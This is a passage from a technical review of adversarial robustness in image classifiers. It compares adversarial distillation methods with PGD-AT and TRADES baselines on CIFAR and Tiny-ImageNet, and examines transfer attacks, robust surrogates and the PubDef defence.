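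With the strongest teacher, TRADES beats all six older distillation methods and loses only to SAAD. With the Chen teacher, every distilled student beats TRADES, by 2.2 to 6.2 points. For MobileNetV2 students with unsuitable teachers, TRADES again falls between the older methods and SAAD, scoring 46.50% compared with 41.0% to 44.8% for the older methods and 48.3% to 49.9% for SAAD.

For the harder datasets, Lee and Chung used teachers that Wang and colleagues had trained on generated images. The students were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a similar network, PreActResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet.

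| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.17% | 18.66% | 45.71% | 10.91% |
| TRADES | 53.37% | 22.32% | 42.06% | 13.33% |
| ARD | 58.13% | 20.84% | 55.69% | 19.90% |
| IAD | 57.59% | 21.00% | 53.75% | 20.56% |
| RSLAD | 56.68% | 22.66% | 53.18% | 21.42% |
| AKD | 58.22% | 20.61% | 54.48% | 17.73% |
| AdaAD | 58.57% | 23.15% | 57.26% | 22.11% |
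| IGDM with AdaAD | 56.36% | 24.81% | 57.15% | 22.52% |
| SAAD | 59.11% | 27.58% | 57.16% | 23.42% |

TRADES ranks in the middle on CIFAR-100, but every distilled student beats it by at least 4.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The distilled students are also more accurate than TRADES on clean images in all three datasets.

### Final and best checkpoints

The PGD-AT and TRADES scores appear to come from the end of training, after robust overfitting had lowered them. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) trained the same baselines in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* and reported results for both the last checkpoint and the most robust one. Their recipe for the CIFAR datasets is almost the same as Lee and Chung's. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

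| Baseline | Lee and Chung | Wu and colleagues, last | Best | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 40.85% | 43.19% | 48.81% | 49.93% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 46.46% | 48.17% | 50.10% | 51.10% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 18.66% | 19.66% | 24.95% | 26.27% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 22.32% | 23.78% | 24.71% | 25.61% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD-AT | 10.91% | 15.86% | 18.06% | 19.30% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 13.33% | 16.40% | 17.35% | 17.69% |

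On CIFAR, Lee and Chung's scores are 1.0 to 2.3 points below those of Wu and colleagues' last checkpoints, and much further below those of the best PGD-AT checkpoints. The gap is wider on Tiny-ImageNet, possibly because Lee and Chung trained for 200 epochs, which left more time for overfitting than Wu and colleagues' 80.

The distilled students' scores seem to come from the last epoch too. Using the last epoch for every method favours those that overfit least. In their second paper, Lee and Chung found that students of an overconfident teacher lost 7.2 points of PGD-20 accuracy on average after their best epoch, while students of a suitable teacher lost only 0.5. Early stopping would therefore barely change the results with the Chen teacher, but it would raise the TRADES baseline to about 50.1%. RSLAD's lead over TRADES would shrink from 4.1 points to 0.5, and AdaAD's from 6.0 to 2.3. ARD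 and IAD would fall below TRADES and match PGD-AT.

Early stopping would also help the students of the strongest teacher. The RSLAD student's PGD-20 accuracy fell 5.4 points between its best checkpoint and the last epoch. If its AutoAttack accuracy fell by a similar amount, the best checkpoint would score almost 50% on AutoAttack, about the same as early-stopped TRADES.

The number of useful teachers also depends on the baseline. Lee and Chung distilled each of 15 teachers with the six older methods. The students' average score beat Lee and Chung's own TRADES score of 46.46% for ten of the teachers, but exceeded 50.10% for only three.

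### Weight averaging

Lee and Chung used weight averaging for SAAD but not for PGD-AT or TRADES. When they added it to the six older methods with the Gowal WideResNet-28-10 teacher, four of the resulting students still scored below the TRADES network trained without averaging.

With averaging, TRADES scores 51.10% in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and PGD-AT scores 50.49% in Pan and Yao's. SAAD with the strongest teacher led TRADES by 3.9 points, but it has no lead over either of these scores. However, the recipes differ from Lee and Chung's. Pan and Yao used another schedule, label smoothing and a different rule for choosing the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues' recipe is closer, but they too picked the best checkpoint. The scores therefore show that the baseline was weak, but they don't show that SAAD is worse than TRADES. SAAD also has a higher clean accuracy, at 84.27% compared with 81.77%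 for the averaged TRADES network.

A good teacher still gives distillation an advantage. Lee and Chung's highest-scoring ResNet-18 student reaches 53.45%, using IGDM with the smaller Chen teacher. This is 2.4 points above averaged TRADES and 3.0 above averaged PGD-AT, even though the student's weights were not averaged. However, it is the best of 90 combinations of teacher and older method, judged on the test set, so part of the lead may be luck. SAAD leads Pan and Yao's averaged PGD-AT by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with leads of 8.9 and 12.5 over Lee and Chung's own PGD-AT.

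### What a student inherits from its teacher

A student can benefit from images that only its teacher was trained on. Lee and Chung's CIFAR students train on the 50,000 original images, but over 200 epochs the teacher supplies 10 million soft labels for different crops and attacks. If the teacher trained on 50 million generated images, the labels it produces, including how much a particular cat resembles a dog, draw on all of them. A results table may therefore correctly list a student as trained without extra data, even though it benefited indirectly from the teacher's. A large teacher can also supply similarities between classes that a small network would not have learned on its own.

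Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet may show this effect. The distilled students reach 53% to 57%, while networks of similar size without an outside teacher reach at most 52.0% in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The teacher scores 65.19%.

Training a teacher on extra data does not always help the student. The Chen teachers produced the best CIFAR-10 students, and Wu and colleagues list the CIFAR-100 network from the same paper as trained without extra images. Several teachers trained on millions of generated images produced far worse students. Identifying the source of a student's advantage requires controls that separate the effects of data, soft labels and computation.

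### Training a small network on the teacher's images

If the teacher used extra images, the most direct control is to train a network of the student's size on the same images without distillation. Published models already allow a rough version of this test, since Gowal's paper used 100 million generated images to train both the WideResNet-28-10 teacher and a PreActResNet-18.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack |
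|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 teacher | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| PreActResNet-18 trained directly on the images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| ResNet-18 distilled with averaged IGDM | 86.09% | 48.18% |
| ResNet-18 distilled with SAAD | 83.69% | 50.35% |

Direct training beats SAAD by more than eight points. The two small networks differ slightly in design and were also trained differently in other ways, so the images may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who has the generated images would do better to train on them directly than to use them only through this teacher. A fairer test of distillation would also give the student the generated images, which Lee and Chung did not try.

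A smaller set of generated images helps less. Wu and colleagues added one million generated images to CIFAR-100 and gained 1.1 points with an 18-layer network and 0.6 with a WideResNet-34-10, although they also changed the activation function and training schedule. So the benefit a teacher can pass on probably depends on how much data it used.

### Self-distillation without an outside teacher

Self-distillation tests whether soft labels help without a larger network or extra data. Lee and Chung used two checkpoints from the same training run as self-teachers. One reduced overfitting and the other made it worse, so soft labels can help or harm even without those resources.

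Wu and colleagues went further and removed the separate teacher. Their method, ADR (annealing self-distillation rectification), gets soft labels from the running average of the network's own weights. For each image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the averaged network's class probabilities $\bar p$ on the clean image, at a temperature that falls during training (from 2.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10).
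2. Subtract the averaged network's probability for the true class from its highest probability. The difference is zero if it classifies the image correctly.
3. Mix the probabilities with the true label, and rely less on the averaged network if it is wrong.
4. Use the mixture as the label for both the PGD attack and the weight update.

If $e_y$ stands for the true label as a probability of 1 for class y, the mixture is

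$$\lambda_x\,\bar p + (1-\lambda_x)\,e_y, \qquad \lambda_x = \lambda - \big(\max_i \bar p_i - \bar p_y\big).$$

The program keeps $\lambda_x$ between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the averaged network gives three classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, but the first class is correct. Then $\lambda_x$ is 0.6 and the new label is 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. The correct class now has the highest probability, but the label still reflects the image's similarity to the second class.

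At the best checkpoint, ADR raises PGD-AT's AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. At the last checkpoint, the gains are 4.0, 4.6 and 3.0 points. More than half of the gain at the last checkpoint therefore comes from reducing overfitting, which early stopping can also do.

The next table compares three methods that all use weight averaging. For SAAD on CIFAR-10, it gives the score with the strongest teacher and then with the Chen teacher.

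| Dataset | PGD-AT | ADR | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.93% | 50.85% | 50.34% / 52.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.27% | 27.51% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.30% | 20.23% | 23.42% |

On CIFAR-100, an outside teacher with 24 times as many weights and 50 million generated images adds almost nothing to the robustness that ADR achieves without one. Lee and Chung chose that teacher as an example of an unsuitable one, so a better teacher might add more. On Tiny-ImageNet, the outside teacher adds 3.2 points of robust accuracy and 8.6 points of clean accuracy, more than self-distillation can account for.

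Wu and colleagues also compare ADR with older distillation methods on CIFAR-100, listing 28.50% for ADR, 26.70% for RSLAD, 25.84% for IAD and 25.65% for ARD. The comparison is unequal because the ADR score includes both weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, which together raise plain PGD-AT to 27.36%. ADR alone scores 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD. These results support using ADR instead of a teacher to save compute, but they don't show that it is clearly better.

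### Counting the teacher's computation

Goldblum and colleagues argued that distillation could save computation when students train only on clean images, because one robust teacher can serve many students. ARD and later methods also generate attacks against each student during training, so reusing a teacher saves only the computation needed to train it again.

Wu and colleagues timed PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 using one graphics card. An epoch took 81 seconds for a ResNet-18 and 575 seconds for a WideResNet-34-10. At 200 epochs, that is 4.5 hours for the smaller network and 32 hours for the larger one. A researcher who trains the larger network as a teacher for one small student therefore uses about seven times the computation of the PGD-AT baseline before distillation begins. If ten students share the teacher, its training adds 3.2 hours per student.

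ADR adds only two seconds per epoch on the ResNet-18 because it needs one extra forward pass per batch. Lee and Chung took about 171 hours to train one student using IGDM with AdaAD, 38 times the 4.5 hours that Wu and colleagues took for PGD-AT on the same kind of card. The code differs, and a smaller teacher would shorten the distillation, but the difference is too large to leave out of a comparison. Any claim that distillation is more efficient should also count the compute used to train the teacher, even if the teacher was downloaded pre-trained.

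### Unseen attacks and shifted data

A network may resist the attack it trained against and still fail on a different attack or on photographs from another source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models for both problems. The CIFAR-10 part has two scores:

- Shifted data: robust accuracy on four other collections of similar pictures and on test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. The attack keeps the usual budget. The score gives equal weight to the new collections and the corruptions.
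- Unseen attacks: average robust accuracy under six attacks on the ordinary test images. They include a larger L∞ budget of 12/255, an L2 attack, changes of colour and small distortions of shape.

Li and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with a faster attack for the usual perturbation budget, and checked that it gave similar results. For CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on shifted data and by the same amount under unseen attacks.

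The first three rows of the table come from Li and colleagues. The others are Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 students of the Gowal teacher.

| Model | Ordinary robust accuracy | Shifted data | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Early-stopped PGD-AT, WideResNet-34-20 | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Single-step training, PreActResNet-18 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |
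| ARD | 40.8% | 25.9% | 18.3% |
| RSLAD | 40.6% | 27.3% | 20.8% |
| AdaAD | 43.3% | 27.4% | 20.6% |
| IGDM with AdaAD | 44.8% | 30.4% | 24.8% |
| SAAD | 50.4% | 35.4% | 27.2% |

Lee and Chung report 76.3% clean accuracy on shifted data for a version of SAAD with a clean loss term. This is slightly above the 76.0% that Li and colleagues report for a WideResNet-70-16, although the larger network is almost seven points more accurate on ordinary images. These figures do not show that SAAD handles shifted data better than TRADES. The two papers probably averaged over different sets of shifts, and Lee and Chung compared only distillation methods on this benchmark, without running PGD-AT or TRADES.

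The unseen-attack scores may be more comparable, and they are less favourable to distillation. The single-step network and the AdaAD student have the same ordinary robust accuracy, but the single-step network scores four points higher under unseen attacks. However, this student had an unsuitable teacher and probably overfitted, so the result is little evidence of how a well-taught student would perform.

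Li and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between ordinary robust accuracy and robust accuracy under many of the shifts. The most robust model in their CIFAR-10 results loses 30.6 points on average over the two kinds of test, and the single-step network loses 18.3, but both keep between 57% and 58% of their original robust accuracy. Extra data and larger networks raised scores mostly along this line and seldom above it. A student that gains ordinary robustness from its teacher should therefore also gain some robustness on shifted data, but probably no more than the linear relationship predicts.

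Ordinary robust accuracy is only weakly related to robustness against attacks that change colours or shapes. One adversarially trained WideResNet-34-20 has only 53.8% ordinary robust accuracy but scores 46.2% under unseen attacks, far above TRADES. Researchers who claim general robustness therefore need to run these attacks on both the baselines and the new defence.

### When to use each baseline

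Standard adversarial training needs only labelled training images. Researchers don't have to choose a teacher or find out what data it used, and the method also works for new kinds of images for which no robust teacher exists. It is the main baseline for any defence that does not use a pre-trained robust model. Both PGD-AT and TRADES are worth running because neither is always better. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, with averaging, TRADES leads PGD-AT by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet.

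Distillation is most useful when the final network has to be small. Lee and Chung's best ResNet-18 student reaches 53.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is within about half a point of a WideResNet-34-10 that has four times as many weights and was trained by Wu and colleagues with PGD-AT and averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, the SAAD student matches the robustness of a WideResNet-34-10 trained with ADR, averaging and adversarial weight perturbation (23.42% against 23.33%), and is 5.7 points more accurate on clean images. A defence presented as producing the most robust small network should therefore beat a student distilled from a well-chosen teacher.

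If a new defence uses a pre-trained robust model in any way (as a teacher, a starting point or a source of labels), the distillation baseline should use the same model. PGD-AT and TRADES are still needed as baselines to show how much the pre-trained model contributes.

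## Testing the baselines with transfer attacks

Transfer attacks craft adversarial examples on a surrogate model without using the target's weights, so they measure how well a defence resists a weaker attacker than the one AutoAttack simulates. They can also reveal that a defence only masks its gradients, as they did with defensive distillation. But they usually find far fewer adversarial examples than white-box attacks do, so high accuracy under transfer attacks alone is weak evidence of robustness.

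### Why attacks transfer

Two linear classifiers with weights w and v are enough to show the effect. An attacker who knows only w moves each input by ε in the direction of w's sign, which changes the second classifier's score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i v_i\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i).$$

If every weight in v has size m, and the signs of the two classifiers' weights agree on a share p of the n inputs, this equals $\varepsilon\, m\, n\,(2p-1)$. For a CIFAR image with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, a direct attack on v changes its score by 0.96. With p = 0.6, the transferred attack changes it by 0.19, which is a fifth as much but about eleven times the typical effect of random noise.

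In deep networks, similar gradients play much the same role. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran 11 attack methods on 24 public CIFAR-10 networks and compared the perturbations they produced for each image. The average cosine similarity was 0.04 among ordinary networks and 0.23 among networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. If every colour value moves by the full budget, the cosine equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of values that two perturbations move in the same direction, so 0.23 corresponds to about 62% of the values. Robust networks therefore seem to share more of their weaknesses than ordinary networks do. But ordinary networks are so fragile that even a poorly aligned perturbation often fools them.

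### Running the test

The simplest transfer test runs PGD on one surrogate and counts how many of the resulting examples fool the target. PGD tends to overfit to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that other networks lack. Most transfer methods are designed to prevent this overfitting.

**Momentum** (MI-FGSM) adds up the gradients from successive steps and follows the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

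Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is +0.3 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. Plain PGD would reverse direction at the second step, but with μ = 1 the sum is +0.2, so the attack keeps going the same way.

**Input diversity** (DI-FGSM) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing some of the gradients, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. A related method, TI-FGSM, blurs the gradient instead.

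**Ensemble attacks** use several surrogates at once, usually by averaging their losses or class scores. GHOST imitates an ensemble with little extra compute by randomly changing one network's shortcut connections at every step. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects different sets of weights along the way. BASES also queries the target and uses its outputs to adjust how much each surrogate contributes to the attack.

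The success of a transfer attack can depend heavily on the number of steps. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks that work without the target's weights and reran some of them for longer. The success rate of one targeted attack, which combines momentum with input diversity, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, while success on the target was still rising, so an attack should continue after it fools the surrogate. Against an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogate kept rising. A tester has access to the target and can measure success after different numbers of steps.

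Suya and colleagues also recommend small budgets and robust targets, because most attacks reach nearly 100% success on undefended networks at large budgets. A report should state what data the surrogates were trained on, because sharing the target's training data makes an attack easier and a real attacker may not have it.

It is equally important to state how the test combines attacks. Measuring accuracy against only the single most successful attack gives a higher figure than counting only the images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, as AutoAttack does.

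### Single-step training and ensemble adversarial training

Transfer tests exposed an early weakness of single-step training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained on FGSM examples could resist single-step attacks computed from their own gradients but fail against attacks transferred from other networks. Sitawarin and colleagues describe a failure that resembles catastrophic overfitting, in which the training attack produces only weak perturbations, but a step along a second network's gradient can still reach an input that the trained network misclassifies.

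Ensemble adversarial training adds examples crafted on other, pre-trained networks to the training set, so the network being trained can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. A quick check for gradient masking in any single-step baseline is whether FGSM examples crafted on an ordinary network fool it more often than FGSM examples crafted on the baseline itself.

Two later defences, DVERGE and TRS, train several networks together to have different weaknesses, so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the rest. In Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, they scored 33.4% and 30.1% under the best transfer attack. Adding adversarial training raised the scores to 59.6% and 66.7%, still below the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained network. Adversarial training is therefore a hard baseline to beat, even for defences designed against transfer attacks.

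### Ordinary surrogates against robust targets

Djilani and colleagues ran the same attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images. All the surrogates were ordinary networks. The table gives the share of predictions that changed. TREMBA, like BASES, combines surrogates with queries to the target.

| Attack | Undefended, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Undefended, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
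|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 1.53% | 88.79% | 10.52% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.31% | 1.94% | 94.55% | 12.11% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 1.33% | 99.66% | 15.16% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 99.56% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 99.84% | 32.67% |

At the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255, every attack in the table changes less than 4% of the robust network's predictions. Quadrupling the computation raised TREMBA's success rate to only 5.24% and did not improve BASES's. But Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, changed 16.05% of the predictions with up to 1,000 queries per image. SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, changed 4.29%.

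These results are good news for anyone defending a system with adversarial training, but they make the test nearly useless for comparing robust baselines. Swin-L, a large transformer, was the most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench when Djilani and colleagues ran their tests. AutoAttack changes 25.98% of its predictions and 50.53% of those of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. MI-FGSM from an ordinary surrogate changes only 0.56% and 1.28% respectively, so both networks look almost perfect under the transfer attack even though Swin-L is far more robust.

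### Robust surrogates

An attacker can also download robust models and use them as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks at 4/255 with a robust WideResNet-101-2 in place of an ordinary one. For the ensemble attacks, they also used a robust Swin-B transformer. Each cell below gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates, then with robust ones.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
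|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% / 15.96% | 0.98% / 12.44% | 0.51% / 8.94% |
| GHOST | 49.36% / 17.95% | 1.13% / 14.15% | 0.53% / 8.16% |
| BASES | 81.08% / 17.94% | 2.36% / 11.95% | 1.26% / 12.55% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% / 67.54% | 4.06% / 10.58% | 1.25% / 4.40% |
| LGV | 87.39% / 81.34% | 2.17% / 2.78% | 1.10% / 1.57% |

Robust surrogates work much better on robust targets and worse on the undefended one. BASES had some advantage against Swin-L because one of its surrogates, Swin-B, comes from the same research group. But MI-FGSM reached 8.94% with only the WideResNet as a surrogate, and that model is unrelated to Swin-L, so the shared origin probably explains little of the increase.

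LGV is an exception because its high learning rate destroys the surrogate's robustness. The weights it collected scored 0% under AutoAttack, while the GHOST versions of the same network averaged 51.54%. LGV's results then resembled those from an ordinary surrogate, with high success on the undefended target and almost none on the robust ones. This is good evidence that the surrogate's robustness, not its architecture, explains the other attacks' results.

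The best transfer result against Swin-L is 12.55%, less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. A transfer test is much more informative with a robust surrogate, but it still doesn't replace a white-box test.

### Why a mixture loses its rank

One target mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one to improve clean accuracy. AutoAttack changes 25.48% of the mixture's predictions, slightly fewer than for Swin-L, but transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates succeed several times as often on the mixture as on Swin-L.

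| Attack | Mixture, ordinary surrogates | Swin-L, ordinary surrogates | Mixture, robust surrogates | Swin-L, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 2.00% | 0.51% | 7.59% | 8.94% |
| DI-FGSM | 2.79% | 0.88% | 7.07% | 8.72% |
| GHOST | 1.70% | 0.53% | 6.69% | 8.16% |
| BASES | 4.77% | 1.26% | 11.77% | 12.55% |

Djilani and colleagues suggest that the mixture is vulnerable to transfer attacks because its ordinary component shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates. Suppose, in a simplified mixture, that the robust component has 70% of the weight and gives the true class a probability of 0.6. If a transferred attack makes the ordinary component give that class only 0.01, the mixture gives it 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.42. With two classes, the prediction is wrong even though the attack didn't affect the robust component. When the robust component is confident enough, it outweighs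 the ordinary one.

The right side of the table supports this explanation. Attacks made with robust surrogates don't exploit the ordinary half's particular weaknesses, and against them the mixture does slightly better than Swin-L in all four rows. TREMBA is an exception, succeeding more often on the mixture than on Swin-L with both kinds of surrogate. The mixture's disadvantage is small, at most 3.5 points in the table. Still, anyone testing a defence that contains an ordinary network should include ordinary surrogates, even if the defence as a whole is robust.

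### A conflicting result on undefended targets

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that attacks made on robust surrogates transferred better to both ordinary and robust targets. They adversarially trained 36 network designs, then ran the main transfer test on a subset, with four small designs as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The test used 2,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

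Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with integrated gradients. At each step, it averages the gradients from 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels, from nearly black to full brightness, and multiplies each average by the corresponding colour value. The next table gives average accuracy over the 32 pairs of designs in each row, with the targets' average clean accuracy for comparison.

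| Surrogates | Targets | Clean | Under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Undefended | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 |
| Robust | Undefended | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 |

In both studies, robust surrogates worked better against robust targets. Against undefended targets, they lowered the success of every attack in Djilani and colleagues' study but increased the average damage here.

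Clean accuracy doesn't explain the disagreement, which is about which surrogates do more damage to the same undefended targets. Those targets have the same clean accuracy in both rows. Clean accuracy does make the robust targets' 13.2% look worse than it is, because they start 14 points lower. Robust surrogates lower the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 points, although this is a larger share of the robust targets' clean accuracy.

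Related architectures partly explain this. Robust surrogates did better in 27 of the 32 undefended pairs, and the exceptions are mostly pairs of models with closely related architectures. The table shows the target's accuracy for three such pairs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate and target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 and DenseNet201 | 8.45% | 11.95% |
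| EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7 | 14.35% | 22.90% |
| ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base | 33.90% | 39.45% |

Djilani and colleagues attacked their undefended ResNet-50 from a WideResNet, which is also a close relative, so the ordinary surrogate should do better there. But its lead with MI-FGSM was 36 points, while the leads in this table are all below nine, so something besides the similarity between architectures must contribute.

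**The strength of the surrogates' training** is a likely explanation. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of only 2/255 and chose checkpoints for most designs by their loss on clean images. Their four robust surrogates keep between 7% and 14% accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255. The GHOST versions of the other study's robust surrogate average 51.54% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The two studies therefore use the term "robust surrogate" for networks that range from mildly to very robust.

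**The attack budget** probably affects how much that difference matters. At 4/255, even AutoAttack fails to fool the very robust surrogate on about half of the images, and many of the perturbations crafted on it may therefore be weak. At 16/255, eight times the training budget, an attack on a mildly robust surrogate should almost always succeed.

Djilani and colleagues tested robust surrogates only at 4/255, and Awad and colleagues ran the transfer test only at 16/255, so we can't separate the effect of the perturbation budget from the effect of training. The budget alone can't explain the results for ordinary surrogates, because in both studies attacks from these surrogates at 16/255 did far less damage to robust targets than to undefended ones.

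The training method could also matter. Awad and colleagues used Free-AT, while the robust networks in the other study were trained with several methods. The studies also used different attacks, and neither varied the training method while holding everything else fixed.

Awad and colleagues attribute their result to the features that robust networks rely on. In an example with an ostrich, a robust DenseNet121 responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to feather texture and background. Attacks that change features many networks use should transfer well. This could also explain the effect of the budget, because disturbing a whole body part may take a larger change than disturbing a texture. A single example is weak evidence for this explanation.

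Researchers could settle this by training one surrogate design at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, then attacking related and unrelated targets at 4/255 and 16/255. Until then, a transfer test should include an ordinary surrogate, a mildly robust one and a very robust one, and report the defence's worst result.

### PubDef and what it gives up

Adversarial training protects against many attacks that someone without the weights could never find, and it costs clean accuracy. PubDef tries to avoid that cost by defending only against transfer attacks from public models. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can't train a surrogate or send many queries. Their procedure has three steps:

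1. Choose four public networks: an ordinary one, one robust to L∞ attacks, one robust to L2 attacks, and one robust to corruptions such as blur.
2. Run PGD on each of them and save several attacked versions of every training image.
3. Train a new network on the clean images and the saved attacks, choosing one of the four sources at random for each update.

Training does not involve attacking the new network itself. N epochs take about as much compute as 16 + 0.2N epochs of ordinary adversarial training, so 50 epochs take about as much as 26. The table compares the resulting network with an adversarially trained network of the same design on CIFAR-10. The transfer column gives accuracy under the most effective of 264 attacks.

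| Network | Clean | Transfer | Square, 100 queries | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |

PubDef gains almost 20 points of accuracy under transfer attacks and keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy, but it loses its protection against other attackers. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%, and an attack using a thousand queries reduces it to 8.8%. An attacker who sees only the winning label needs an average change of about 12/255 per colour value to fool it, compared with 39/255 for the adversarially trained network and 7/255 for the undefended one.

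The protection generalises surprisingly well within its threat model. Accuracy is 90.3% under the four attacks used in training and only 1.7 points lower under the strongest of all 264. Attacks using an ensemble of four public models did no better than those using the best single surrogate. But the protection depends critically on the choice of training sources. Accuracy under transfer fell to 60.1% without the L2-robust source and to 56.9% without the corruption-robust one, both below the adversarially trained baseline. An attacker who trains a private surrogate might exploit a similar gap.

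The comparison is less fair on ImageNet, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 used as the baseline is one of the attacker's 24 public models. The attacker therefore has the baseline's exact weights but not PubDef's. A fair test would keep both networks secret. PubDef scores 63.0% and the baseline 36.2%, which is close to the 34.96% the baseline gets under AutoAttack, as one would expect. The CIFAR-100 baseline is also among the attacker's models, but the CIFAR-10 baseline isn't, so the lead of almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 is the better estimate of PubDef's advantage.

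Sitawarin and colleagues suggest defending against query attacks by adding random noise to each input. With the stronger of two noise levels, PubDef scored 79.8% after 1,000 queries by the Square attack, and the adversarially trained network scored 78.9%. But the same noise raised the undefended network from 0.2% to 66.2%, so most of the protection comes from the noise. An attack that averages over the noise would be a better test.

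PubDef is a useful baseline for a defence claimed to stop transfer attacks from public models while its weights stay secret. If the claim also covers query or white-box attacks, PGD-AT is still needed as a baseline.

### Query attacks on distilled students

Sitawarin and colleagues, Djilani and colleagues, and Awad and colleagues did not test students made by adversarial distillation. However, AutoAttack includes Square, so a student's accuracy under AutoAttack is a lower bound on its accuracy under Square alone. For Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 students distilled from the Chen WideResNet-34-20, that bound is 50.58% with RSLAD and 52.43% with AdaAD.

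Distilled students would probably keep more accuracy against Square alone than against the full AutoAttack ensemble. In Croce and Hein's tests, the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues scored 9.1 points higher against Square alone than against AutoAttack, and TRADES scored about 6 points higher. A similar gap would be unsurprising for distilled students.

RayS and SPSA are two other common query attacks. RayS uses only the predicted label and searches for a direction in which the decision boundary is close. SPSA, the gradient-free method of Uesato and colleagues, needs the class scores. AutoAttack includes neither, so either could reduce a student's accuracy below its accuracy under AutoAttack. If that happens, gradient masking is the likely reason.

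Scores under the three attacks aren't interchangeable. The large difference between Square and SignFlip on the robust ResNet-50 suggests that an attack that uses only labels will usually find fewer errors in the same number of queries. To compare distillation with PGD-AT, a researcher should run the same attack, with the same number of queries, on a student and on a PGD-AT network with the same architecture.

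### The public teacher as a surrogate

Distillation may also create a weakness that PGD-AT doesn't have. Many students learn from public RobustBench teachers, so an attacker who guesses the teacher could craft adversarial examples on it and use them against the student. No published experiment appears to measure how well such attacks transfer.

Attacks crafted on the teacher should transfer better to its student than attacks crafted on an unrelated network. Robust surrogates transfer better to robust targets, and training a student to match its teacher should make their gradients more alike. The risk may be greatest with AdaAD and IGDM, because they match the teacher on more than the clean image. Suya and colleagues make a related point about model extraction, in which an attacker gets a better surrogate by training a copy on the target's answers. In distillation the defender trains the copy,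 and an attacker can use the public teacher as the surrogate.

Lee and Chung measured only transfer from student to teacher, and two teachers resisted about 99% of the images crafted to fool their students. Images crafted against the teacher might still fool the student, because the teacher is usually more robust. But the result does suggest that the two networks can have quite different weaknesses when the teacher is overconfident.

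A test would need no new training beyond the usual baselines:

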